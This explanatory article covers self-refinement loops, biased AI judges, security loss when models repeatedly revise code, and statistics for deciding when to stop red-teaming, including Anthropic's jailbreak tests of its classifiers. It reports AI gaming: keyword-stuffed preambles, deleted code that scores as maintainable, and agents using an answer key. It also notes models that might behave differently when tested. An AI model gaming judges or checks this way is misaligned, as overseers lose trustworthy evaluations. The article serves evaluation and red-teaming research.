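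To find out why, Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. The gap between judge and readers was clear when both copies saw the same history, and wider with three earlier rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, though with 23 essays per setting, a real gap could have gone undetected. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and readers' scores for its essays were rising again by the later rounds. The researchers suspect that two copies of one model misread the rubric in the same way, and more so as their shared history grows. They did not test different models as author and judge.

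These models are old, but the same gap appears in recent work on training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained models for five rounds on a judge's verdicts, with no correct answers for comparison. The judge's score stayed near 0.9 while accuracy on new questions barely changed. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 44% to 93% after one round. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's scores didn't inflate.

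A score can also rise through crude changes that don't improve the output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that tuned prompts to raise a judge's scores. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program began adding a standard preamble full of them to every explanation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, mentions models that deleted the code altogether, because an empty file gets a perfect score for maintainability.

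### Programs that lost security as a model improved them

Most coding loops test whether a program does what it should. These tests rarely cover what an attacker could make it do, so a revision can pass all of them and still introduce a security hole.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed several automated scanners and an expert review. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of request, with no human edits in between, producing 400 revised programs. Using scanners and manual review, the researchers found an average of 2.1 flaws per program in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one series of requests to speed up a memory allocation function, GPT-4o removed the function's bounds checks in the first round, and by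 the tenth it had added pointer arithmetic that risked a buffer overflow.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 programs in Python and Java. With four kinds of request for each program, this gave 96 chains of ten revisions by GPT-4o. At the end, 43.7% of the chains had more flaws than at the start, according to a scanner. The two studies used nearly the same requests:

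| Request in every round | Flaws found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that ended with more flaws in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Make it faster | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve it, with no details | 67 | 44.5% |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 28.6% |

Asking for security helped in both studies, but it didn't prevent new flaws. Shukla and colleagues found that when asked for security, the model often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that didn't fit together. The percentages from Chen and colleagues are only approximate. Each kind of request had 24 chains, and none of the four figures corresponds to a whole number of chains.

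Some of this loss comes from the design of the experiments, because a program that starts with no known flaws can only stay the same or get worse. Similarly, a highly accurate model that revises its answers has more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. The programs also grew more complex, and flaws increased with complexity. Human programmers also introduce flaws when they fix bugs. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites a study of 78 security flaws introduced this way at Mozilla.

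Revision can improve security when the starting code is poor, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that revision makes code less secure. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five coding models reflected on the security of their own code for three rounds. The average share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, and 6.0 of the 8.7 percentage points came in the first round. Later rounds occasionally undid earlier repairs. Revision is most likely to make code less secure when the code is already good, the request is about something other than security, and nobody checks security between rounds.

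Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, counting only critical and high-severity flaws. The scanner found more of these flaws at the end than at the start in 4.2% to 10.5% of chains. These figures can't be compared with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which covers flaws of every severity. Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the code without taking part in the loop, found more reliability problems at the end than at the start in 42.5% to 52.5% of chains. These included unfinished functions and resources that the program never released.

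Running the scanner after every round and rejecting any revision that adds a flaw may still let security problems through. When Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-Nano, no chain ended worse than it began by the scanner's count. But the reviewing model found more hidden security problems at the end than at the start in 20 of 96 chains (20.8%), compared with 12 of 96 (12.5%) when the loop had no protection. Chance could produce that difference, so it is weak evidence that the scanner made things worse. The results are better evidence that some chains got worse without the scanner detecting it, although no human confirmed the reviewing model's findings.

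The scanner missed these problems because it checks for known dangerous patterns, not for missing safeguards. In one example, the model was asked to "simplify the code" and deleted a function that checked user input. The database query still had the recommended form, so the scanner reported nothing new. The researchers' method lists such safeguards beforehand and rejects any revision that removes one. With this method, only two of the 96 chains gained hidden problems.

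### What it shows when a text stops changing

A text is at a fixed point when another round of revision returns it unchanged. This shows only that a particular model, given a particular prompt, has no further changes to make. If the model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will leave that date in place in every round. Similarly, when a red team's count of new failures levels off, the team may have run out of ideas while some failures remain unfound.

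In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine learning conference abstracts for ten rounds. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely next word, all 50 settled at a fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 47 did so, after an average of 4.7 rounds. But four of the 50 abstracts revised at temperature 0 changed again in the tenth round.

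Some of this speed probably comes from the prompt, which included instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. If the prompt had required three improvements in every round, the same abstracts might never have stopped changing, but that wouldn't have made their claims any more or less true.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, first revision and final version of ten of the abstracts, and picked the final version as the best every time. It also gave all three versions five out of five for technical fidelity, which here means keeping the original meaning. Exaggerated results in the original could therefore remain in the final version without lowering its score. The study is reasonable evidence that an abstract needs only a few rounds of polishing, but it didn't test whether the final text was correct, and no human experts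 judged the quality.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, use a simple mathematical model to explain how a process can settle in the wrong place. An estimate θ moves a little at each step in response to feedback:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + b)

L measures how far the estimate is from the truth, ∇L is the slope of L, η is the step size, and b is a constant error in the feedback. The estimate stops moving only where ∇L + b is zero. Since ∇L is zero at the truth, the estimate can't stop there unless b is also zero.

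Suppose the true value is 10, L is half the squared distance from it, η is 0.5 and b is 2. Starting from 0, the estimate moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, and approaches 8. Each step is half as long as the one before. The same would be true if the feedback were correct and the estimate were approaching 10, so someone who watches only the size of the steps can't tell the two cases apart.

The researchers prove the result for bowl-shaped functions with a single lowest point, and for feedback errors that settle to a nonzero constant. They also demonstrate it by training a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems. In the training data, they multiplied the correct answers to questions about percentages and ratios by 1.25. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its training data, fell from 0.237 to 0.007 and levelled off. Accuracy on new questions of this type dropped from 67%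 to 6%, while accuracy on other questions fell only from 77% to 70%. Both the proof and the experiment concern training, so they apply to a model revising a text only by analogy. The analogy fits best when the critic makes the same mistake in every round.

### Why repeated judging doesn't remove bias

A tester who distrusts a single score from a judge may ask for several and average them. Suppose the right score for an output is μ. Each time the judge scores the output, it gives μ + B + e, where B is a bias that stays the same and e is noise that averages zero and has variance σ². The average of k scores then misses the right score by B + ē, where ē is the average of the k noise terms. Squaring this gives

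B² + 2Bē + ē²

The middle term averages zero because ē does. If the repeats are independent, the last term averages σ²/k. So

expected squared error = B² + σ²/k

More repeats shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

In the preregistered study *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured both terms. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human markers on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points fewer. Across the panel, repeat scores of the same essay had a standard deviation of only about 43 points. With these figures, the formula gives Sonnet 4.6 a typical error of 194 points for one score, 191 for the average of three and 189 for the average of 100.

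The real error was larger, at 243 points for the average of three. The judge's bias also varied from essay to essay, and the human marks, which came from websites that correct practice essays, contain errors. But errors in the human marks can't explain why the judges disagreed so much with one another. On the English essays, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

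Sunkavalli sums up the result as "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Nine of the twelve judges needed only one score to meet a common standard for consistency, and the other three needed two, so a tester who checked only consistency would have approved all twelve.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, found the same pattern with 996 short answers to science questions. Three models marked each answer three times, and the reliability of their averaged marks was between 0.977 and 0.992, where 1 means perfect consistency. When the researchers turned the marks into passes and fails, 83% to 85% matched the official labels. But the reported error rates imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a marker that failed every answer would still have matched about 75% of the labels.

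Bias does less harm in comparisons. If a judge marks every essay 189 points too low, the difference between two essays' scores is still right. But a biased judge can reliably show whether the tenth draft is better than the first only if its bias stays the same from draft to draft. In the essay experiment, the bias grew because the author was revising to raise that judge's scores.

### When agreement is good evidence

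Agreement between repeated answers often predicts that an answer is correct. If a model answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 answers will be right 92% of the time. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a majority vote of three answers helped even on competition mathematics, where the model was usually wrong. Wrong answers to an open-ended problem can differ from one another, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

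Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of 11 answers is right 25% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse.

The errors also have to be independent, which is harder to achieve. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) assumes that answers from separate conversations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. On that assumption, repeating a question soon produces at least one correct answer, as long as the model sometimes gives one. But for some questions the most likely answer is wrong, and repetition only adds apparent support for it.

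Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of its yes-or-no questions, and wrong 90% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 74%. When it gives the same answer five times, that answer is right only 80% of the time. If every error were independent, it would be right 99.5% of the time. The model repeats its answer as often on the questions it usually gets wrong as on the others, so even a hundred identical answers would be right only 80% of the time.

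Real models do encounter questions like these. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that one plausible wrong option can attract all of a model's answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions, and the model was confidently wrong in every replication on 28% of them. A minority of the questions may have been ambiguous or had the wrong official answer. Some of the agreement also depended on the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions.

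Using several models helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide as much evidence as five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

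Choosing a model because it agrees with itself is also risky. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a set of clinical errors that doctors had confirmed. The pattern held between models but disappeared within each one, and ten models is a small sample. The result is still a warning against using self-agreement to choose a model that will check its own work.

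A developer can check how reliable agreement is by asking the model questions with known answers, several times each, and measuring how often it is right when all its answers match. This doesn't work if the model can recognise a test, because it could behave well in every test and differently in use. Repeating the tests would then produce more good results without revealing the difference.

### Checks that can expose a stable error

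Before trusting a self-refinement loop, the developer can plant known mistakes in copies of the work and count how many the loop repairs. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a report contains a serious factual error, and the loop settles without changing any facts. If the loop repairs 90% of planted errors of that kind, the chance of an error falls to about 4%. If it repairs only 30%, the chance falls to about 23%, so the report is hardly more trustworthy than before. Both estimates assume that the loop leaves correct facts alone.

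The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A model is likely to miss errors that it would make itself, so mistakes from earlier projects are a better choice than invented typos. The number of planted errors also matters, because a loop that repairs all 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar errors. The same check works on judges. If a developer deletes the function that validates user input and the security score doesn't fall, the score can't be used to detect that kind of loss.

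The easiest way to get a different judge is to have the same model score the work in a new conversation, without the history. In the essay experiment, this brought the scores back in line with the readers'. Using a model from another company may also help, but only to a limited extent, because different models' errors are correlated. The second judge should stay outside the revision loop, because an author that receives its comments can start revising to raise that judge's scores too.

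The developer should also keep the judge on the same version, because updating it can change the scores even when the quality of the output hasn't changed. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. For four of the five version changes in the study, scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. Detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays.

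**External verifiers**, such as tests and proof checkers, don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they check only part of what matters. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) studied models that translate ordinary arguments into a formal language that a computer can check. On a set of everyday reasoning problems, one method revised its translations until the proof checker accepted 99.7% of them. Only 66.3% were both accepted by the checker and rated faithful to the original argument by a separate judge. Most of the rest were valid proofs of something the original argument didn't say.

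Adding a second check usually helps, but if it rejects a correct version, the loop continues and may end with a wrong version that passes. Xu and colleagues derive limits on this effect for a fixed series of drafts. Suppose a loop returns a correct passing version for 60% of problems and a wrong one for 20%. The developer adds a check that rejects 5% of those correct versions and misses 30% of the wrong ones. The share of problems with a wrong version that passes will then be between 6% and 23%. The upper limit is the original 20% plus 5% of the 60%, so a check that never rejects correct work can't raise the share.

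The model also must not have access to the verifier's answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents that found the answer key scored 100% on six sets of tests, while runs that didn't use it scored between 35% and 89%.

**Restarts from different drafts.** An early mistake can affect every later revision. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly refined its own solutions. A majority vote over separate solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. The developer can therefore generate several first drafts in separate conversations, run the loop on each and compare the results. If a question has only one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one is wrong.

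Matching results are weaker evidence. In the numerical example with biased feedback, an estimate that starts from 20 also ends at 8. Exposing this kind of error requires new evidence that bears directly on it. Zhang and colleagues showed this in a simulated search, where the model had picked the wrong region as the best in 19 runs. Ten extra observations from random places corrected none of those runs, while five from near the better region corrected all of them. The researchers knew where to look, which a developer usually won't, but someone who doubts a particular claim can check it directly instead of rerunning the whole loop.

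**A human-scored sample** is the most direct way to estimate a judge's bias, and it can be small. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli measured each judge's average error on a sample of human-scored essays and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error across the panel fell from 191 points to 167 with ten essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about individual essays, which a single correction can't remove.

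Human raters should score outputs from the last round as well as the first, because the judge's bias may have grown in between. They should also score outputs that weren't used to tune the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

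## Deciding when to end red-teaming

Red teams often stop when a round of attacks finds no new kinds of failure. A graph of the number of kinds found so far against the work done is called a discovery curve. It usually rises steeply and then flattens. A team may take the flat part to mean that few failures are left, but the curve also flattens when the testers are tired or all attack in similar ways.

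A tired red team may make fewer attempts per round, and so find fewer new kinds of failure even when they are no harder to find. Suppose a team finds eight kinds of failure in 400 attempts in its first round, and one new kind in 50 attempts in its fifth. In both rounds, it found one new kind per 50 attempts. To detect tiredness, the team should plot discoveries against attempts rather than rounds or weeks.

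A team can't tell from its curve of cumulative findings whether its testers are too similar. If a system has 30 weaknesses and the team's methods can reach only 12, the curve flattens at 12 however hard the team works.

### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Part of each message's key came from a book of three-letter groups, and they wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group they had not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of an online textbook on software testing, explains their solution, the Good-Turing estimate:

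chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and n is the number of observations. Suppose a red team has made 60 successful attacks, which fall into 18 kinds, and six of those kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind is about 6/60, or 10%.

This works because any of the 60 attacks could have come last. Six of them are the only examples of their kind, so only those six would have been discoveries if they had come last.

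If a kind has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n independent observations is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's average value, Σp(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the next observation is new averages Σp(1 − p)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller. The estimate is therefore a little too high on average, regardless of how many kinds there are or how common each one is.

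The Fuzzing Book tests the estimate on simulated Enigma messages. After 2,000 messages, 802 three-letter groups had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

One round without a new kind of attack is weak evidence for stopping. If each successful attack has a 10% chance of being a new kind, a round with ten successful attacks will produce no new kinds 35% of the time (0.9^10). The team would need 29 successful attacks in a row without a new kind to bring that probability below 5%.

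With only 60 successes, the estimate is also imprecise. If f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, its standard error is roughly

√(f₁ + 2f₂ − f₁²/n) / n

With four kinds seen twice, this comes to 6 percentage points, so the true chance could be from almost zero to about 22%. If no kind had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but even then the team could not conclude that it had found every kind.

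The same counts can be used to estimate how many kinds exist. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found. In the example, this gives 18 + 36/8, or 22.5, so four or five kinds have yet to be found. A related formula predicts that another 60 successes would reveal about three of them. These predictions can be too low. In one of the book's experiments, a program received 200,000 random inputs, which exercised 61 different combinations of its code. Chao's formula estimated a total of 65.5, but another 200,000 inputs raised the count to 67.

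Three details affect what the 10% means:

- It is the chance for the next *successful* attack. If the 60 successes took 12,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind of failure is 6/12,000, or 0.05%.
- It depends on how the team sorts its attacks. An analyst who divided the same 60 successes into 30 kinds, 15 of them seen once, would get 25%. The team should write down its categories before counting.
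- It treats all kinds alike, so the unseen ones could be trivial or worse than anything on the list.

### How software testers use the estimate

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. It has no natural stopping point. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, says the decision to stop rests mostly on experience and guesswork, and proposes treating fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. Each input corresponds to an animal and each kind of program behaviour to a species, and the rare species in the sample indicate how many the survey has missed.

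When a fuzzer has found no security flaws, Böhme counts something more common, such as the paths that inputs take through the program. If inputs are sorted both by path and by whether they expose a flaw, the first input to expose one will be of a new kind, because none has done so yet. The chance that the next input is of a new kind is therefore at least as high as the chance that it exposes a flaw. If five paths have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the estimated chance that the next input exposes a flaw is at most about five in a million.

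Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, for a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew. The fuzzer in these tests, AFL, creates new inputs by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. This breaks the assumption that every input comes from the same distribution, a problem Böhme calls adaptive bias. However, a 2021 follow-up by Böhme and two colleagues, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers of this type, so an engineer who relies on them may stop far too early.

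Human red teams adapt too. When an attack works, testers tend to try variations of it. If the team in the example makes 60 more successful attacks, all variations of the most common kind, the estimate falls from 6/60 to 6/120, or 5%, although the team hasn't looked anywhere new. Counting each line of attack once, however many variations succeed, would prevent this.

Developers care more about the defects users will encounter than about those a fuzzer will find. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to reports from beta testers. If 200 reports include four defects that were each reported by only one tester, about 2% of users would encounter a defect that testing missed.

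The upper bound they describe holds only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of the samples, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated the risk almost half the time. With 100 reports, it was at least as high in 89% of the samples.

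The method also needs a record of how many people found each defect. Public bug lists don't provide this, because people usually report each bug only once. Red-team reports have the same problem if the organisers pay only for the first report of each weakness. Almost every kind of weakness would then appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 100% however thorough the testing had been.

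### A new attacker may find different failures

The Good-Turing estimate describes what would happen if the same testers continued in the same way. Suppose one kind of attack makes up 0.1% of a team's successes because nobody on the team has the right background for it. The team has a 94% chance of never seeing it in 60 successes. An attacker with that background might use it in 30% of their successes, so the team's estimate of 10% doesn't predict what share of that attacker's successes will be new to the team.

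A second team with different skills can directly check how complete the first team's list is. If 14 of the second team's 50 successes are of kinds missing from that list, the list fails to cover 28% of what attackers like the second team can do. This can happen even when the first team's discovery curve is flat.

The overlap between the teams also gives an estimate of the total. Suppose the first team found 18 kinds of weakness and the second found 15, with nine in common. The second team found half of the first team's kinds, so its 15 may be about half of all kinds, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 24, so about six remain to be found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. It assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent, but some weaknesses are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. That increases the overlap and makes the estimated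 total too low.

A flat curve is therefore a much better reason to change the testers than to stop testing. The case for stopping is stronger when a team with different skills also finds little new.

### A test with one stop for failure and another for a pass

A list of failures doesn't tell the team when it can say that a system has passed. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* gives a rule for audits in which the tester chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. The researchers define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. They then test two hypotheses at once:

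- **The model's null:** the system has no failure mode.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m cases, the auditor's way of choosing cases will settle on a failure mode and stay there.

The audit stops when the evidence rejects either null. The system fails if the rejected null is the model's and passes if it is the auditor's. Testing only the model's null could never produce a pass, because a lack of evidence against the system might only mean that the auditor had looked in the wrong places.

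Each hypothesis has its own e-process, a running total of the auditor's bets against it. The auditor rejects the hypothesis when the total reaches 20. Suppose the threshold is 80% accuracy. To test the model's null, the auditor can bet that accuracy on the chosen cases is 60%. Each wrong answer then multiplies the total by 0.4/0.2, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the auditor has found a group on which the system is right only half the time, the total will reach 20 after roughly 15 cases.

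The bet against the auditor's null starts at case m. If the auditor bets on 90% accuracy, each right answer multiplies the total by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each wrong one halves it. A pass takes at least 26 right answers, so with m set at 50, the earliest possible pass is at case 75. Each wrong answer delays a pass by about seven cases, because it uses up one case and takes about six right answers to offset.

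The wait until case m is unavoidable. The paper proves that before then, no test with a 5% error rate can pass a sound system more than 5% of the time, because the auditor might still find a failure mode. The two hypotheses can't both be true, since nobody can settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist, so the chance of a false verdict stays at 5% or less even with two tests running.

A pass shows only that this auditor didn't identify a failure mode. It supports the claim that none exists only if the auditor's method would eventually choose groups on which the system scores below the threshold whenever there is a failure mode. Random sampling combined with a statistical model that learns where the system does badly can meet this condition, given enough data. Adding expert knowledge also helps, especially when there are few cases. An auditor who tries only familiar attacks may never meet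 the condition.

In experiments with a set of science questions, the researchers simulated systems that did badly on chemistry, by a large, medium or small amount, and one with no failure mode. An automated auditor that learned from each result found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed plan, which frequently passed the flawed systems. An auditor that knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. When the system had no failure mode, the auditors that learned needed more cases to pass it than those with fixed plans, so a quick pass may be a sign of a weak audit.

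A second experiment audited a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor wasn't given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on those where the model was least accurate.

The method suits this kind of problem better than a search for rare jailbreaks. A weakness that affects one request in 10,000 is far rarer than the 5% group in these experiments, so a pass would not rule it out. A high safety threshold also requires many more cases. If the system has to be safe 99% of the time and the auditor bets on 99.9%, a pass requires at least 332 safe answers after the budget.

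### Checking that reported patterns are real

A red team's list of failures can also be too long. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is a single bad output, from a failure mode, which is a pattern that predicts when bad outputs will occur. One harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, but doesn't prove a claim such as "the model gives harmful answers when asked in French".

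Madras and colleagues had language models search for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the searching model used its own judgement, the false discovery rate (the average share of reported patterns that are not real) was 40% or more for every method they tried.

To reduce it, they spent half of the queries on finding patterns and the other half on testing them. They then kept only the patterns with enough evidence. Suppose a team reports 20 patterns, calculates an e-value for each (a measure of evidence like the total in an e-process), and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. It sorts the patterns by e-value and keeps the top k, where k is the largest number for which

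k × (the k-th largest e-value) / 20 ≥ 1/0.10

A lone pattern needs an e-value of 200, but the team can keep five patterns if each reaches 40. In the experiments, this procedure lowered the false discovery rate to about the target. It also lost an average of 36% of the true discoveries, because it left fewer queries for searching and some real patterns had too little evidence.

The researchers' own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss by basing the threshold on the number of patterns it tested rather than on a maximum chosen beforehand. It found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same 10% target. None of the five tasks involved safety failures. A pattern that holds on new queries may also still depend on how the searching model phrases its prompts.

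False discoveries also affect the decision to stop. A marking error is likely to be listed as a kind of failure seen only once, which raises the Good-Turing estimate. If three of the six failures seen once in the earlier example were errors by the judge, the estimate would fall from 10% to 3/57, or about 5%. The team should therefore recheck such failures before deciding whether to continue.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

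Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its models for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has published unusually detailed records of its attempts to break the classifiers. It is mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

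*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. About 183 people actively took part over two months, and the researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

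One report seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a mistake in how they had set up the system and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could have used the mistake.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long test in February 2025, in which the company invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did on the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the company had planned a five-day test, it would have reported that nobody cleared all eight. The company announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more effort.

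The public test doesn't prove that the defence had become weaker. If each of the 183 active participants in the first test had a one in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, there was a 58% chance that none of them would. If we calculate the rate per hour instead of per person, that chance was about 28%. So the first result would not have been surprising even if the two systems were equally hard to break. By the rule of three, 183 failures show only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would succeed with similar effort.

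The conditions differed as well. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release. In the public test, an automated grader gave participants feedback on how they were doing, which real attackers would not have.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four later tests. They define a high-risk weakness as an attack that answers more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

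| System | Testers' queries | High-risk weaknesses | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version, and none found a universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate of high-risk weaknesses in the table, but testers found only one, which is too few to show that it is the strongest system. If it were no better than the earlier design, testers would still have found at most one high-risk weakness about 12% of the time, and if it were no better than the third system, 48% of the time. Both figures treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

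The third system shows why the choice of testers matters. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for it. Expert attackers outside the programme found several, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A flat discovery curve within the programme would not have indicated that these jailbreaks existed.

Anthropic has continued to change its safeguards. In August 2026 it changed its model Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also be used to cause harm.

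The company also looks for misuse after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. This monitoring samples real attackers, which no red team can do. However, the percentages leave out any misuse that the stronger classifier misses.

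### Testing again after a fix

When a developer fixes a failure, the count of clean tests restarts at zero, because the earlier tests were of a different system. The count also restarts when a developer loosens a safeguard, as Anthropic did for biology.

The old Good-Turing estimate no longer applies either. Suppose 20 of 100 people trying out a program report a crash on the sign-in screen, and two other defects appear once each. The estimated chance of meeting an unseen defect is 2%. Once the developer fixes the crash, those 20 people can get past the sign-in screen and may meet defects that nobody has seen. Similarly, a red team whose favourite attack stops working will spend its time on others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that each estimate is valid only for the version of the software that people tested.

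Developers often check a fix by rerunning the prompts that caused the failure. If any still cause it, the fix has failed. If the system blocks them all, this is only weak evidence that the fix is general, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a narrow fix that recognises only those prompts would also block them.

New versions of the attack are more informative. Suppose a narrow fix would block 70% of new versions and a general fix would block all of them. A narrow fix would then block ten independent new versions only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), so if all ten fail, the odds that the fix is general rise by a factor of about 35.

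Rerunning old prompts can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a team saves 50 prompts that each worked once but have only a 30% chance of working on any attempt. If the team applies a fix that does nothing and reruns each prompt once, about 15 will work, and the team might report that it cut successful attacks by 70%. To avoid this, the team can rerun the prompts on both the old and new versions, with the same number of attempts on each.

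Saved prompts also tend to suit the defence they were written for. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their first test on several versions of the system. Even a model with no safety training or classifiers gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had altered the questions to get past the classifiers. The improved classifiers did better on this sample than the classifiers the participants had attacked, but the researchers warn that nobody had targeted the new version, so the prompts were an easier test for it.

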